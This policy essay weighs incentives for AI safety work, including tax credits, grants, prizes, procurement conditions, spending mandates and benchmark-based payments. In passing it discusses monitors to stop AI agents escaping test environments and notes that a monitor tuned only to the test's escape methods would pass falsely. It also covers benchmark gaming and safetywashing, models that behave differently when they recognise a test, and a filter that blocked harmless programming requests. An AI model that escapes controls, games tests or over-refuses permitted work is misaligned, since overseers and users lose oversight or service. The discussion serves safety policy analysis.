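A tax credit for safety work depends heavily on some other rule. Without that rule, the government would have to pay the full cost of the work, and the developer would still gain nothing by doing it. A credit also does little at first for a company with no tax to pay, unless the government pays it in cash.

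The United States has had a general tax credit for research since 1981, but it does not favour safety over capability. A 20% credit for all AI research would also lead the developer in the example to do the safety work. But it would cut an $8 billion training bill by $1.6 billion, which would encourage larger and possibly more dangerous models.

Public money can also replace private money. Suppose the developer's safety spending totals $3 billion, including $2 billion it already spends on making its model reliable because customers pay for that. A 20% credit on the total would cost the government $600 million, of which $400 million would subsidize work the developer was already funding. The government could give the credit only for spending above the previous year's level, but a developer planning a large increase might cut its spending the year before to get a larger credit.

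In Tsoy's theory of ordinary chatbot errors, a subsidy raises both safety spending and companies' profits.

### Research grants

Grants mostly go to researchers outside the frontier developers. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time it announced its first grants, it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it.

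More than 800 teams applied and 60 received grants of £50,000 to £1 million. One team of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The AI Security Institute had said it would open another round in the summer, but it now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

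The whole fund would cover less than a day of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which averaged about $69 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's contribution adds to safety research only if the company would not otherwise have spent the money on its own safety teams.

Small grants can still have large effects, because every developer can use a published method. If a £1 million project found a way to do the $1 billion of safety work for $800 million, the saving would change the developer's decision just as the 20% credit did. Most projects won't achieve anything like this. Even without a release rule, grants can produce new knowledge, but developers still need a reason to use it.

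American proposals are somewhat larger. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It would let CAISI sign contracts with frontier developers, for example to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. But even the whole $84 million would not quite close the $100 million gap for the developer in the running example.

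In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a very large subsidy for one developer's computing makes disaster very unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by helping the developer improve performance faster than safety. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it.

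These subsidies reduce the price of all computing. Even if they covered only safety computing, a developer that already buys some could spend the savings on capability.

### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A prize pays for a result, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. But the prize has to be large enough to cover the risk of failure. If an attempt costs $100 million and has a 25% chance of winning, the prize has to be worth more than $400 million to attract a purely commercial team.

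The Institute for Progress proposes prizes for technology that lets companies or countries check how others are using their AI chips. Small prizes would go to whoever solved well-defined problems. In a larger contest, each team would get its own computers and make mock agreements with the others about how to use them. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.

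An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if it meets certain conditions, often made before the product exists. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to help supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children.

Manufacturers that joined promised to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The fund paid them another $3.50 per dose on an early part of these sales. The donors' target was 200 million doses a year, and each company's maximum share of the fund depended on how much of that target it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could receive up to $225 million. But it earned the money only by delivering vaccines that countries had asked for.

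The first two companies to join, GSK and Pfizer, had already developed their vaccines for richer markets. The commitment therefore gave them more reason to expand production and sell cheaply than to invent something. This fits Finkelstein's finding that higher expected sales led to more clinical trials but no clear increase in early research.

A commitment to buy a safety tool would need a much more detailed contract. For example, a government that wanted a monitor to stop AI agents from escaping a test environment would have to specify what share of escape attempts the monitor must stop, how many false alarms it may raise, and which models it must work on. Independent testers would need to use escape methods the inventor had not seen. Otherwise, the inventor could build a monitor that recognised only the methods used in the test.

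The government could pay for use, as the vaccine fund did. For example, it might promise the inventor $20 million a year for each frontier developer that runs the monitor, for up to five developers and four years. The inventor could earn up to $400 million, and the government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. Because models change quickly, the monitor would have to pass a new test each year.

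Commitments like this can work without a release rule if developers are willing to use the tool. Paying the inventor doesn't give developers a reason to use it, so the government might have to pay them too.

The Institute for Progress also recommends advance purchases of antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Such drugs could protect people from an engineered virus no matter which AI model helped design it, so this protection does not depend on AI developers' cooperation.

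### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy AI from developers that have not done certain safety work. It can do this without power over the rest of the market, but developers that do not need its business can ignore the condition.

Suppose there is no release rule, and government contracts make up $500 million of the $10 billion in the running example. The developer would not spend $1 billion to keep them. To justify that spending, the contracts would have to be worth at least $1 billion, or 10% of the total, which is more likely if several governments set the same condition.

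A purchasing condition is more effective alongside a release test. If $500 million of the $3 billion that depends on release comes from government contracts, and the developer can keep those contracts only by doing the safety work, the work is worth $1.15 billion to the developer instead of $900 million, and the developer does it without a subsidy.

Governments do not always use their buying power for safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, criteria that have little to do with catastrophic harm. The later dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use shows that a government may even penalise a developer for restricting how its models are used. A developer can also make a separate version for the government and leave its main product unchanged. Anthropic sells special Claude Gov models to American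 national security agencies.

### A required share of spending

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which Bengio and his co-authors published in *Science* in 2024, asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It warns that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors that take more risks.

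In the only week for which Anthropic has published a figure, about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Raising that share to a third would take more than five times as much safety computing.

A legal minimum for safety spending would not depend on a release rule, because developers would have to spend the money whether or not it improved their sales. It would also bind their rivals. But it would not control what the spending achieved. A developer with a $9 billion research budget would have to spend $3 billion on safety, and if it had no other reason to care about external harm, it would choose the safety projects that helped its products most.

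The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, instead proposes minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether the extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The mathematical model covers one developer over 18 months, as its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At first, the developer devotes half of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.

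Taking computing power from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computers freed when that research ends. Gan compares how much risk each option removes for the same loss of service.

In Gan's main case, if customers could use all those computers at once, it is better to take the extra safety computing from customers than from capability research. Capability research becomes the better source when it takes more than about 64% of the developer's computing, because a small cut to it then causes less delay. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the extra safety computing should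 come from capability research.

Gan also finds that when customers pay, the developer should do more of the safety research early, because what it learns reduces the danger at every later stage. In the main case, customers give up about two months' worth of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan assumes the starting risks and how well safety research works.

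### Paying companies to leave the riskiest research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded in August with a plan in which the government would first identify the point at which automated research becomes severely risky. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move staff and computing to safety research, protecting society from AI's dangers, or wider use of existing AI.

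This plan addresses internal research directly, so it does not need a release rule. It could also be cheaper than a subsidy for safety alone, because a developer can earn money by serving more customers with its computers.

In the running example, internal use earns the developer $350 million a month. Suppose the same computers could earn $250 million a month from customers. The developer would need $100 million a month to switch them to serving customers, but $350 million a month to switch them to safety research that brought in no money. If the reward for either switch were the same, it would choose to serve customers. The government would therefore have to pay much more for safety research than for customer service if it wanted both.

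Paying only companies that have passed the danger point would also reward them for passing it. A developer that had avoided the riskiest research would receive nothing. This would conflict with one of the institute's own principles, that policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The government could instead pay every developer for its safety research, but it would be paying for a lot of work they already do.

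For now, the institute recommends only that CAISI write guidelines that set the danger points and explain how companies could move resources while staying commercially viable. It does not yet ask companies or the government to commit to them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI research would outweigh the drawbacks.

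### What counts as safety spending?

Most of these policies require someone to decide what counts as safety work. As with a tax on capability computing, developers would have a reason to mislabel their research. With a 20% credit, a developer could save $200 million by describing $1 billion of capability research as safety research. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

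A government could pay for better scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, so that it doesn't have to judge the purpose of research. This works only if a higher score means a safer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general capability.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

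| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| It gives answers that people should prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| It treats different groups of people equally (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| It does not just repeat the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
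| It lacks knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a developer could raise its score on these just by training a larger model. A government that paid for better TruthfulQA scores would be subsidising capability.

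Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting this kind of progress as safety research. They suggest that companies do it to look responsible, especially under pressure from regulators, and that researchers do it to win grants. More public money for safety would strengthen both motives.

A funder can't judge a safety benchmark only by how closely its scores correlate with capability. A benchmark that measures how often models repeat misconceptions may have a high correlation, but a model that repeats fewer of them really is safer in some uses. A test that gave random scores would have a low correlation and be useless. A funder could largely remove the effect of capability by comparing the same model before and after the safety work. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep making this comparison voluntarily, because researchers have abandoned similar practices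 before, but a government could make it a condition of payment.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 newer models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would get a headline score of 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. A company paid according to this score could therefore earn money with a model that doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

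The link with capability also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. R-Judge's main score had a 76% correlation with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 16%.

Models also ranked differently on different benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

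A government would therefore do better to pay for improvements on several tests, including one that measures whether the model still does harmless work properly. It would also have to change the tasks in these tests often, as with a release test.

### Safety research that also raises capability

Some work improves both safety and capability, so even an honest developer cannot classify all its spending as one or the other. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models better at refusing dangerous requests, but also helped make them popular products.

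Such work can increase total harm even when it makes each use safer. If it halves the expected harm from each use of a model but makes the model so useful that people use it three times as much, total expected harm rises by half. The benefits of the extra use may justify more ordinary errors, but they are less likely to justify making the model better at helping someone make a weapon.

This overlap also makes it harder to choose a spending requirement in advance. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by setting the share of spending that must go to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

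Developers already have a commercial reason to fund safety research that improves their products, so a government would probably achieve more by funding research that customers will not pay for, such as studying whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But some of the resulting safeguards will make products less attractive, as Anthropic's stricter filter did when it blocked more harmless programming requests. Without a release rule, liability or a purchasing condition, developers may leave even free safeguards of this kind unused.
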